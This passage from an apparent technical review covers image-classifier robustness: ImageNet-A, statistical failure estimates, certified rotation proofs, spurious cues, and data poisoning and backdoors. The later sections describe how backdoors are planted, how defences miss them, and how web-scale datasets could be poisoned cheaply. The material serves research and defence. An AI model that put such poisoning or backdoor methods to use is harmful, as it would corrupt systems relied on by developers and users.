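ImageNet-A takes the opposite approach, using only unmodified photographs that a classifier got wrong. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded pictures for 200 classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. They ran two versions of a common network, ResNet-50, on ten crops of each picture. They dropped the picture if either version labelled any crop correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same mix-up could appear, such as a Persian cat labelled as a lynx, and chose clear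 pictures by hand.

For dragonflies, the researchers started with 81,413 photographs. Keeping only those the classifiers got wrong left 8,925, and limiting repeated mix-ups reduced these to 1,452, from which the researchers picked 80 by hand. Each chosen dragonfly therefore counts about 1,000 times as much in the test as it would in the original collection. The number 80 also does not measure how common such failures are, since the researchers could have picked hundreds more with more time.

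A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% of ImageNet-A right, while ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on standard photographs of the same classes. The researchers estimate that their graduate students got about 90% of ImageNet-A right. Networks of other designs, which had not been used to filter the pictures, also did badly, so the failures are not specific to one model. Adversarial training reduced accuracy to 1.68%. Pretraining on ten times as much data raised a ResNet-50's accuracy to 11.4%, and the best vision transformer, a newer design, reached 28.2%.

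These scores are historical and are of little use for judging current models. Researchers still use the pictures, for example in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of models that combine images and text. A high score today would show that a model avoids the mistakes ResNet-50 made, but the model could still have blind spots of its own. If someone repeated the filtering with a current model, that model would score zero on the new set by construction, however rarely it failed in ordinary use.

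The filtering also changes what "natural" means. Under the definition of Taori and colleagues, the pictures in ImageNet-A are natural because nobody modified them, but the dataset doesn't reflect how often such pictures normally occur, because researchers selected them by searching for failures. *Natural Adversarial Examples* is an accurate title if "natural" describes each photograph and "adversarial" describes how the researchers chose it. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* uses "natural" more broadly, since its "natural adversarial variants" include both ImageNet-A and pictures to which someone digitally added misleading text.

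### Estimating how rare a failure is

A tester can also estimate how common failures are, instead of asking only whether one exists. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, define the failure probability as

p = P(s(X) ≥ 0)

Here X is a random input from a distribution that the tester specifies, and s measures how close the classifier is to an error. For an image, s can be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class, so it reaches zero when the answer is about to change.

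If p is one in a trillion, random testing would need trillions of tries. Webb and colleagues instead use multi-level splitting, which works towards the rare errors in stages. They draw 10,000 random inputs, keep the tenth that come closest to an error, and copy these until they have 10,000 again. They then move each copy at random, but reject any move that takes it further from an error than the furthest input they kept. They repeat this with a stricter cut-off each round, multiplying the estimate by one tenth each time. If 30% of the inputs cause errors after six rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or three in ten million.

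The team tested this on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal methods had already settled 500 questions about the network and shown that errors were possible in 172 of them. Ten billion random draws per question missed the errors in eight of those 172, while splitting found an error in all of them. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for the random draws.

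Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turned a related method into a pass-or-fail test. The user sets a critical probability of failure and a limit, such as 1%, on the chance of passing a network that fails more often than the critical probability. The version that needs the least computation tracks only two inputs. It repeatedly replaces the one further from an error with a new input that is closer to an error than the one it replaces. If no error appears after a set number of steps, the network passes. With a 1% limit, the test needs at most 64 steps for a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and 167 for 10⁻³⁰, though each step runs the network dozens of times. The guarantee holds only if each replacement is close to an independent random draw.

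Tit and colleagues compared their test with formal proof on 225 cases from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, using a critical probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ as the threshold. Their test passed all 107 cases that the formal method certified, but it also passed nine that the formal method rejected. They attribute these nine to failures with a probability below that threshold. Such failures are too rare for anyone to meet by chance, but a method that searches for them directly can find them.

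Every such estimate depends on the assumed distribution. A classifier might fail on an image only at tilts between 25 and 26 degrees. If tilts from −30 to 30 degrees are equally likely, it fails 1.7% of the time. If tilts instead follow a bell curve centered on 0 degrees with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, it fails about once in five million photographs. The worst case is the same under both assumptions. The draft ISO standard lists this family of methods, statistical reliability engineering, among its measures of robustness, so a test report that uses it should state the distribution as well as the probability.

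### Proving that no angle fails

Testing a sample of angles can miss failures between them, but a proof covers every angle in a range. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, produce such proofs for rotation and similar changes. As an image turns, the brightness of each pixel follows a curve. Their software calculates the curve at a few angles and fits one straight line below these points and another above them. The curve might still cross a line between the points, so the software also calculates a limit on how fast the curve can change and uses it to move the lines far enough outwards to enclose the whole curve.

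A second program carries these limits through the network and calculates the lowest possible score for the right class and the highest for each other class. If the right class's lowest score is larger than every other class's highest score, no angle in the range can change the answer. The limits are tighter over small ranges, so the method divides a wide range into short intervals and verifies each one separately, as *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) also does.

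On the first 100 test images of each dataset, Cohen and colleagues certified 98% of handwritten digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and 65% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees. On TinyImageNet, a set of more varied photographs, they certified 18% for rotations of up to 5 degrees, using a network with no special training for rotation.

A classifier may still be right about an image that has no proof. When the researchers divided the digits' range into intervals of 6 degrees instead of 1, the share they could certify fell from 98% to 86%, with the same network and images. The certified share is therefore a lower limit on worst-case accuracy, while a search such as Engstrom's grid gives an upper limit. The two limits can be far apart. Tit and colleagues compared methods on small pixel changes to handwritten digits, and in one comparison a formal method certified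 62% of images while their statistical test passed 97%.

A proof holds for accidents and attacks alike because it covers every angle in its range, no matter who chose the angle or how likely it is. A proof up to 10 degrees doesn't cover a tilt of 11, which an attacker could choose. It also applies only to particular images and to a mathematical rotation of their pixels, which is simpler than a real change of viewpoint. Cohen and colleagues, most of whom work at Airbus or the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Their method so far handles only classification, so they still have to extend it to finding objects in a scene.

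### Whether rare failures matter

Many worst cases may be too rare to worry about. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, argue that adversarial measures can be inappropriate when disturbances arise by chance. Webb and colleagues add that a network that recognises objects on the road will almost certainly never be perfect, so its manufacturer needs to know how often it fails. On this view, a developer who spends months removing a failure that no user will ever meet has less time to fix failures in fog and rain, which are common.

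One reply is that small failure probabilities produce regular failures when a system is widely used. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) makes the related point that critical applications need accurate failure probabilities, not just a general sense of safety. Suppose a million cars each read 100 signs a day. If each reading has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the cars will misread about 100 signs a day. If the chance is 10⁻¹⁵, they will misread about one sign every 27,000 years. Scale is a good reason to measure small probabilities carefully, but it doesn't justify treating every possible failure as equally serious.

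Rare conditions can also persist. If an installer mounts one camera in 10,000 at a tilt that causes errors, average accuracy across all cameras will look excellent, but that camera's owner will get wrong answers every day. Random tests that draw a new tilt for every picture hide this problem because they treat errors as independent, when the same camera keeps making them.

The objection is weakest when someone has a reason to look for the failure. Webb and colleagues accept that, against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are. The search may require no expertise. In Engstrom's worst-of-10 test, ten random tries per image reduced ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 48%, with no knowledge of the network's internals. A driver who wants to avoid road tolls could mount a number plate at slightly different angles until the bills stop coming.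 The plate would still be genuine, and a passer-by would only see that it was crooked.

A driver might tilt a number plate to fool a plate reader, or a loose screw might leave the plate at the same angle. If Article 15 of the AI Act applied to the reader, the robustness rule in paragraph 4 would cover the loose screw, and the cybersecurity rule in paragraph 5 would cover the driver's trick. A test that drew angles at random could easily miss one at which the reader fails, while a search over the same angles could find it without anyone first deciding which paragraph applies.

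## Misleading cues learned from the training data

A classifier can fail on a sharp, ordinary photograph that nobody altered or selected to make it fail. If most ducks in the training photographs are on water, a model can reduce its training error by associating water with ducks, and may then misclassify a duck on a lawn. The link between water and ducks is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but not in general.

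Training favours any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people consider it relevant. Suppose a classifier separates waterbirds from landbirds by the background alone. Its accuracy is the share of photographs in which the background matches the bird. If that share is 95% in the training data, the classifier looks good. Its accuracy falls to 50% in a place where half the backgrounds match, and to zero if someone always chooses the wrong background.

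### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study this problem. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes or forests. In the training set of 4,795 images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. The smallest combination of bird and background has 56 images.

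| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | about 1,060 | 56 |
| Landbirds | about 180 | about 3,500 |

After ordinary training, a standard network labelled every training image correctly and got 97.3% of test images right on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group. The average barely reflects the low score because it weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so a fall in this group's accuracy from 100% to 60% would lower the average by less than half a percentage point.

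Sagawa and colleagues then trained networks to reduce the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

R(f) = max { E_Pg[ℓ(f(x), y)] : g is one of the groups }

Here P_g is the distribution of images in group g. This is the general formula R(f, U), where U is the set of all mixtures of the four groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its groups, so no mixture can have a higher loss than the worst group.

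The new objective was not enough by itself, because a network that fits every training image has almost no loss left to reduce in any group and makes errors only on new images. The researchers therefore also stopped the network from fitting the training data perfectly, for example by penalizing large parameters much more strongly.

| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
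|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Worst-group | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Worst-group, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Worst-group, strong penalty, extra weight on small groups | 93.7% | 90.5% |

The penalty made the ordinary network much worse on rare images. When a network cannot fit every image, training to minimize average loss favors errors on the few dozen rare ones, because those errors add the least to the average. Worst-group training removes this incentive by minimizing the loss on whichever group has the highest loss.

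Worst-group training requires someone to suspect the cue beforehand and record it for every training image, though a rough guess at the cue can still help. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, hair colour is correlated with gender, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. A network with ordinary training and the strong penalty classified hair colour correctly for 37.8% of the group it did worst on. Worst-group training raised this to 86.7% when the groups were based on gender, and to 78.9% when they were based on lipstick instead, along with four irrelevant attributes.

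Success on Waterbirds also does not guarantee robustness to other changes. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare groups, the worst-group accuracy of most methods fell notably. The paper also notes that three of the species labelled as waterbirds are landbirds, so small differences between methods on this dataset deserve little weight.

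### Markers on chest X-rays

Waterbirds contains a misleading cue by design, but developers of medical systems may not know that their data contains one. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported that their models could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar models to find out what such models relied on. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays, mostly taken from scientific papers and websites, and the negative ones from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis, even if it had nothing to do with the lungs.

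The models did well on new images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images also did badly on images from elsewhere, even though both the positive and negative Spanish images came from one region. Simpler models had the same problem. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

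Maps of the most influential pixels sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The edges of the image were also important. To test whether the letters mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, only four raised the negative image's odds more than the letters did, and none lowered the positive image's odds more. These results show that the markers can matter a great deal, but they come from one pair of images and don't measure the average effect.

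Testing a model at a second hospital can miss a misleading cue if the cue also predicts the diagnosis there. The researchers found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays taken at hospitals they had not trained on. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the second hospital, a model could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the test. The study shows that the COVID-19 models could have done this, but does not show that they did.

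### Learning from images with the wrong labels

People can see a marker or a background once someone points it out. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that classifiers also use predictive patterns that people cannot see, and that many adversarial examples work by changing these patterns.

They define a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

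E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker makes the worst small change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. To find out whether such features alone are enough to learn from, the researchers ran this experiment:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. They assigned each class a wrong target class by a fixed rule, such as "cat" for every dog.
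3. They changed each training image slightly until the classifier gave the target label. To a person, the dog still looked like a dog.
4. They labelled the altered image with the target class, "cat".
5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these images only.
6. They tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new classifier labelled 43.7% of the clean test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In this example, every training picture labelled "cat" looked like a dog to a person. A classifier that had learned only the visible shapes would have labelled clean dogs as cats and got almost everything wrong. The new classifier often labelled real cats correctly, so the faint changes from step 3 must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

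Accuracy was higher, at 63.3%, when the researchers chose the targets at random, but this result is harder to interpret. The search for harmful changes can add faint traces of visible features, such as the shape of an ear, and with random targets nothing in the data counteracts them. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh found that this effect contributed slightly to the random-target result but found no evidence of it under the fixed rule.

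In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that they mainly contained features used by an adversarially trained model. A classifier given ordinary training on these images was considerably resistant to attack. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, not only on how developers build or train the network.

Non-robust features differ from the backgrounds in Waterbirds because they still predict the label on new photographs of the same kind and fail only when something disturbs them. In *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), Gilmer and Hendrycks still treat them as one case of a wider problem. They argue that models pick up superficial correlations, and that small attacks are just one way to break them.

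### Features, bugs or both

Other researchers reproduced the main result but disagreed about its meaning. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes how to construct adversarial examples that contain no useful features. Nakkiran searched for changes that fooled one classifier while ten others, trained on the same data, still gave the right answer. These changes fooled the intended classifier 98.6% of the time but produced the same error in a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. With a standard attack, the new classifier made the same error 52.1% of the time.

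Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with wrong labels. A classifier trained on his special examples got only 2.5% of clean images right, while one trained on standard adversarial examples got 23.7%. His examples exploited quirks of a single network, so training another network on them did not help it classify clean images.

He also showed that such quirks can arise when the data have no fragile features. He trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand very large changes to the images. When the network was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, it failed on almost every test image after a change about one-ninetieth as large. The same network was robust if he stopped training early.

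Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the adversarial changes may not be necessary. He trained a classifier briefly, until it got 63.1% of test images right, and collected the 18,768 training images it had mislabelled. He then trained a new classifier on these unaltered images with the first classifier's wrong labels, and it got 49.7% of test images right. Wallace argues that a model's mistakes reflect what it has learned, so a second model can partly copy the first by training on them.

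Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they agree this happens but see it as support for their view. If a model links green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog", and a second model that trains on this mistake will also learn to link green with frogs. Learning the link improves the second model's accuracy on real images only if the link is useful there. They also accept Nakkiran's examples and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

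Standard attacks change patterns that help classify ordinary images, so repairing quirks in individual networks will not remove all vulnerability. It is still unclear how much of the vulnerability comes from these patterns and how much from the quirks. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that the main cause may be that networks represent more features than they have dimensions to keep apart, so the features overlap. They add that researchers have not agreed on a basic mechanism.

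### When adversarial training strengthens a misleading cue

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training can increase a model's reliance on misleading cues, even though it discourages the model from using patterns that a small change can reverse.

They start with a linear model that predicts a number from core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which are only correlated with it. If an attacker can change the input by at most ε, the largest squared error is

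(|y − ŷ| + ε‖θ‖)²

where ŷ is the prediction before the attack and ‖θ‖ is the size of the model's weights. The way to measure that size depends on the kind of attack. If the attacker has a limit on ordinary distance, which researchers call an ℓ2 attack, it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

Suppose a model gives one core feature a weight of 1, so the size of its weight vector is 1. If the model instead gives 0.5 to the core feature and 0.5 to a closely correlated spurious one, the size falls to √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71. The predictions hardly change on familiar data, but an attacker can now shift them only about 71% as far, because the same budget has to be divided between two features. Adversarial training rewards this reduction, so the model comes to use the spurious feature.

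An ℓ∞ attack limits the change to each feature separately, so the relevant size of the weights is the sum of their absolute values. That sum is 1 with or without the spurious feature, so the feature gives no protection. It does help if its values are larger. If they are three times as large, a weight of about 0.17 has the same effect on the prediction as 0.5 did before, and the sum falls to about 0.67.

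Moayeri and colleagues tested whether adversarial training makes image classifiers rely more on misleading cues, using ten models trained against ℓ2 attacks and ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks. One test measured how much accuracy fell when objects appeared on random backgrounds instead of backgrounds from their own class. The drop was larger than for an ordinary model in nine of the ten ℓ2 models and five of the ten ℓ∞ models. For one network design, random backgrounds reduced accuracy by a relative 9.7% after ordinary training and 18.9% after the strongest ℓ2 training. On Waterbirds, the accuracy gap between common and rare groups widened for all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models.

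The loss depended on whether the new data broke the correlation. Adversarially trained models have lower accuracy in general, so the researchers divided each model's accuracy on the new data by its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. This ratio was about the same for all models on pictures with simulated noise and blur, which leave the backgrounds in place. It was lower for the adversarially trained models on photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings.

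This is consistent with Ilyas and colleagues, because the two papers concern different cues. A small change to each pixel can erase a faint pattern but can't easily turn a forest background into a lake, so a background can be robust in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues and still be misleading.

| Cue | Under a small attack | In a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the bird | Mostly holds | Holds |
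| Background | Mostly holds | Often fails |
| Faint pixel pattern | Fails | Holds on similar photographs, uncertain elsewhere |

A misleading cue can improve a classifier's accuracy under adversarial attack. Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a slight red or green tint that was correlated with their class. The classifier was more accurate under attack when this correlation was stronger in training, as long as the test images had the same correlation. A provider who tests attacks only on data with the same cue as the training data could therefore report better cybersecurity under Article 15(5) of the AI Act while the system becomes less robust under Article 15(4).

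### Sentence structure as a cue

In language models, the misleading cue can be a sentence's grammatical structure. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies links between subject areas and sentence structures, which it describes as sequences of parts of speech. In its opening example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar structure.

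To test the effect under controlled conditions, they further trained three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on 21,606 examples in which each type of fact had its own sentence structure. They then asked for the same facts in either the familiar structure or one that belonged to another subject. The table shows the results for the largest model.

| Wording of the prompt | Familiar structure | Structure from another subject |
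|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Words with opposite meanings | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

Replacing key words with their opposites hardly affected the answers, but using a sentence structure from another subject cut accuracy by more than a third. Structure therefore sometimes mattered more than meaning. However, the model usually failed when the words were random, even in the familiar structure, so the question about a clouded Paris is an extreme example among these tests.

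Like the makers of Waterbirds, Shaib and colleagues put the correlation into the data themselves, so this experiment shows that models can learn such a link but not how common it is. Their tests of existing models gave mixed results. On a task about the sentiment of short texts, an OLMo-2 model fell from 85% to 48% when synonym prompts used another subject's structure. Llama-4-Maverick, a larger model, fell only from 84% to 81% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. They also found that links between structure and subject can weaken a model's safety training.

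### The same cue under three labels

An X-ray classifier that relies on the style of the left or right marker, as the COVID-19 models did, can fail in three ways without any change to its parameters. Its accuracy may drop at a hospital that uses different markers, which engineers would call distribution shift. If the marker that suggests disease is common at a clinic with mostly elderly patients, those patients will get more false alarms, which is a fairness problem. Someone could also paste that marker onto an image to obtain a false diagnosis. This is a security weakness, and the marker works like a backdoor, although nobody planted it.

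| What happens | Usual label | Test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A new hospital uses other markers | Distribution shift | Accuracy on that hospital's X-rays |
| One group of patients has the misleading marker more often | Fairness | Accuracy for each group |
| Someone adds the marker | Security | Change in output after adding the marker |

Article 15(5) of the AI Act covers the pasted marker, while Article 15(4) only loosely fits the new hospital or a new X-ray machine. Neither paragraph deals directly with unequal accuracy between groups. A provider with separate teams for cybersecurity, robustness and fairness might therefore investigate the same weakness three times.

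Swapping the markers, as DeGrave and colleagues did, reveals the model's reliance on them without assuming who or what will change them. The test does not measure the risk, which depends on how markers vary between hospitals, which patients have which marker, and who can edit the images. It also works only for cues that a tester has thought of and can change, and a patient's sex is much harder to change in an image than a letter in the corner.

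The label can also lead a provider to choose the wrong fix. A team that treats the marker only as a security weakness may use adversarial training against small changes, which made models rely more on backgrounds in a study by Moayeri and colleagues. Covering the markers, or collecting X-rays in which marker style is unrelated to disease, would address the cause in all three situations.

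## Poisoned training data and natural changes in data

A marker on an X-ray can become a misleading cue by accident when a developer combines images from two hospitals. Someone could also create such a cue deliberately by adding X-rays that pair the marker with the wrong diagnosis. This is data poisoning, which means changing a model's training data in order to change its behaviour. The definition depends on intent, and the data may not show what anyone intended.

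### One equation for attacks, errors and skewed samples

Suppose a developer wants a model for inputs that follow a distribution P, but a share ε of the training examples comes from another distribution, Q. The model then learns from

(1 − ε)P + εQ

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) uses this mixture to study poisoned language models, but the mixture also describes data that nobody poisoned. If an attacker supplied 100 of 10,000 photographs of road signs, ε is 1% and Q is whatever the attacker chose, such as stop signs with a certain sticker, labelled "speed limit". If an annotator mislabelled 100 of the photographs by mistake instead, ε is still 1%, but Q consists of ordinary pictures with wrong labels.

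The equation can also describe an unrepresentative sample. If 80% of a speech recogniser's training recordings are of men when only 50% should be, and Q contains only men, then ε is 60%, because 0.4 × 50% + 60% = 80%. The equation is less useful when a group is missing. If the recordings include no women, ε must be 100%, because any remaining share of P would include some women.

Damage can be large even when ε is small. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out that large networks tolerate a lot of random noise in their training data, but a minuscule amount of deliberately chosen noise can cause specific mistakes. The choice of Q therefore matters, just as it matters whether a change to an input is random or worst-case.

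Halder and colleagues trained language models on partly corrupted text to measure how general quality falls as the contamination ε grows. The decline in quality on clean text was roughly Cε^a, where C and a are constants for a given model and length of training. A standard argument predicts a = 2. Training on clean data ends near the lowest point of the loss, where the slope is zero. Contamination moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and near that point the loss rises with the square of the distance. Halving the contamination would therefore cut the damage to a quarter. However, the measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, so developers cannot rely on this rule.

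### Which inputs the poisoning affects

The general formula R(f, U) kept the classifier f fixed, but a poisoner changes f itself. If f_Q is the classifier that results from training on the mixture, the poisoner chooses Q to raise

E_D[ℓ(f_Q(x), y)]

where D is the distribution of inputs on which the poisoner wants errors. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, in effect classify poisoning by the choice of D. It can be all inputs, a handful of particular inputs, one subgroup, or inputs that contain a trigger. Poisoning of the last kind creates a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. Unless D covers all inputs, the attacker usually wants accuracy to stay the same outside it, so that nobody notices.

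In one experiment on CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues added 126 poisoned images to the training data. The classifier then misclassified 74% of one subgroup, while its accuracy on other images barely changed. They also poisoned census records used to predict income, and defined groups by education, race and gender. When they added as many mislabelled records as a group had members, the error rate rose by 46.7 percentage points in the worst-affected group and by an average of 14.8 points across the ten worst-affected. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that groups still differ widely in how susceptible they are when the attacks are stronger.

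An annotator who consistently misjudged one group could produce the same records without intending harm. Each main type of poisoning has an accidental counterpart, and the same test would detect both.

| Aim of the poisoning | Accidental counterpart | Ordinary test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy in general | Label errors throughout the data | Average accuracy on trusted data |
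| Errors in one subgroup | Wrong labels for that subgroup | Accuracy for the subgroup |
| A backdoor | A cue that happens to predict one label | Accuracy on inputs with the trigger |

As with Waterbirds, average accuracy can hide errors in a small group. Testing each group separately can reveal them, but only for groups that the tester thinks of. Jagielski's team found some of its subgroups by clustering images that a network represents similarly, and such a cluster may not have a name. To find a backdoor this way, the tester would have to guess the trigger.

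All three tests need trusted data. If a developer tests the model on data held out from the contaminated set, repeating the wrong labels will raise the model's score.

### Whether a backdoor differs from an ordinary feature

An attacker can plant a backdoor without mislabelling any images. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the label "cat" unchanged. Models trained on these pictures were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. An attacker may not even need to alter the training data, because adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball". Deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

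Khaddaj and colleagues argue from such examples that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data. For example, an attacker might add hats to photographs of cats, or a developer might collect photographs from owners who like to put hats on their cats. If the two training sets are identical, a program that examines only the data must classify them the same way, so it will misclassify one.

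The mixture equation leads to the same conclusion. The developer sees only the total, (1 − ε)P + εQ, and cannot separate the two parts without knowing something about P. The data are also consistent with ε being zero, in which case the total is P. Statisticians often solve this problem by assuming that P has a known shape, such as a bell curve, and treating distant points as suspicious, but nobody has a comparable description of all photographs.

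Every defence therefore depends on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Some defences expect poisoned examples to form a separate cluster inside the network, but an attacker can design examples that blend in. Others look for a small trigger and may miss a large one, such as a hat. Another approach assumes that poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones, which may be false if their labels are correct. Other methods guarantee that altering a few training examples will not change a model's answer, but they lose accuracy because models need some rare examples to do well.

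Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average score for the given label on examples with a certain feature, when the training set contains k other examples with that feature. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example adds. To estimate it, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random parts of a poisoned CIFAR-10 training set, and they repeated this for each of eight attacks. At first the assumption held for seven of them. In the eighth, 5% of the images had the trigger, which was so many that one more made no difference. Using smaller random parts solved the problem.

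The defence removes the highest-scoring training images and trains a new model. For one attack, this raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 20% to 85% and lowered it by 1.6 percentage points on clean images. But the method detects strong features whether or not an attacker planted them, so it may also flag a natural feature. The developer then has to decide whether the model should rely on the flagged feature.

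Natural triggers appear to be common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 of them in 56 models downloaded from the internet. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65. This fits the argument that a scanner detects only the triggers its designers had in mind. It does not show that every planted backdoor has a natural counterpart.

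*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that only someone with a secret key can use, whereas anyone who discovers a natural weakness can exploit it. The origin of a weakness can therefore affect the risk, even when inspecting the model cannot reveal that origin. Planting these backdoors requires a malicious trainer, not just malicious data.

The argument of Khaddaj and colleagues also allows for evidence from outside the training set. A developer with an earlier copy of the cat photographs could see that someone had added the hats. When a picture doesn't show whether a feature is an attack, records of where the feature came from may settle the question, as with a sticker on a road sign.

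### Jeans, chairs and wheels as triggers

In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) looked in existing photographs for everyday objects that could serve as triggers. They recorded which objects appear together in two public collections, then chose objects that often appear alongside many others, such as jeans, chairs and wheels. Jeans appear in many pictures of guitars, motorcycles and umbrellas. The researchers gave the pictures containing the trigger the same wrong label and made them 20% of the training data, with the rest made up of pictures without the trigger.

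For three triggers from one collection, the backdoored models gave the planted label to 68% of new pictures with the trigger. They correctly classified 72% of pictures without the trigger, compared with 79% for models without a backdoor, so an ordinary accuracy test might have raised suspicion. Four existing defences failed. The best found about 65% of the relabelled pictures, but removing those pictures and retraining reduced the attack's success by only 4% on average.

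This only partly supports the argument about indistinguishable features. The photographs are genuine, but a person can see that a guitar labeled "horse" is a mistake. The cats in hats are harder to detect because all their labels are correct.

Everyday triggers also make it harder to classify a failure by its cause. If a passer-by in jeans sets off a backdoor, an attacker created the weakness but the passer-by activated it by accident. Wenger and colleagues excluded triggers such as hands and eyes because these could easily appear in a picture unintentionally.

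### Poisoning a dataset from the web

An attacker also has to get the chosen examples into the training data. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures later, when they may have changed. Carlini and colleagues calculated that for $60 they could have taken over enough abandoned addresses to replace 0.01% of the pictures in either of two datasets, each listing hundreds of millions of pictures. In a simulation, replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of a dataset, changed a model's label for a chosen picture in 60% of cases.

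The researchers looked for signs of real attacks of this kind and found none. By a measure that counted even slight differences, about 183 million of the roughly 400 million pictures in one dataset had changed since its release. The researchers examined a few thousand of the websites involved, including those with the most changed pictures, and none looked malicious. Many still belonged to their original owners, and others were for sale. Ordinary changes to the web had therefore affected thousands of times as many pictures as the $60 attack would have.

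One remedy is to publish a digital fingerprint of each picture and reject any download that does not match. It works no matter who changed the picture or why, but it also rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study adopted fingerprint checks.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

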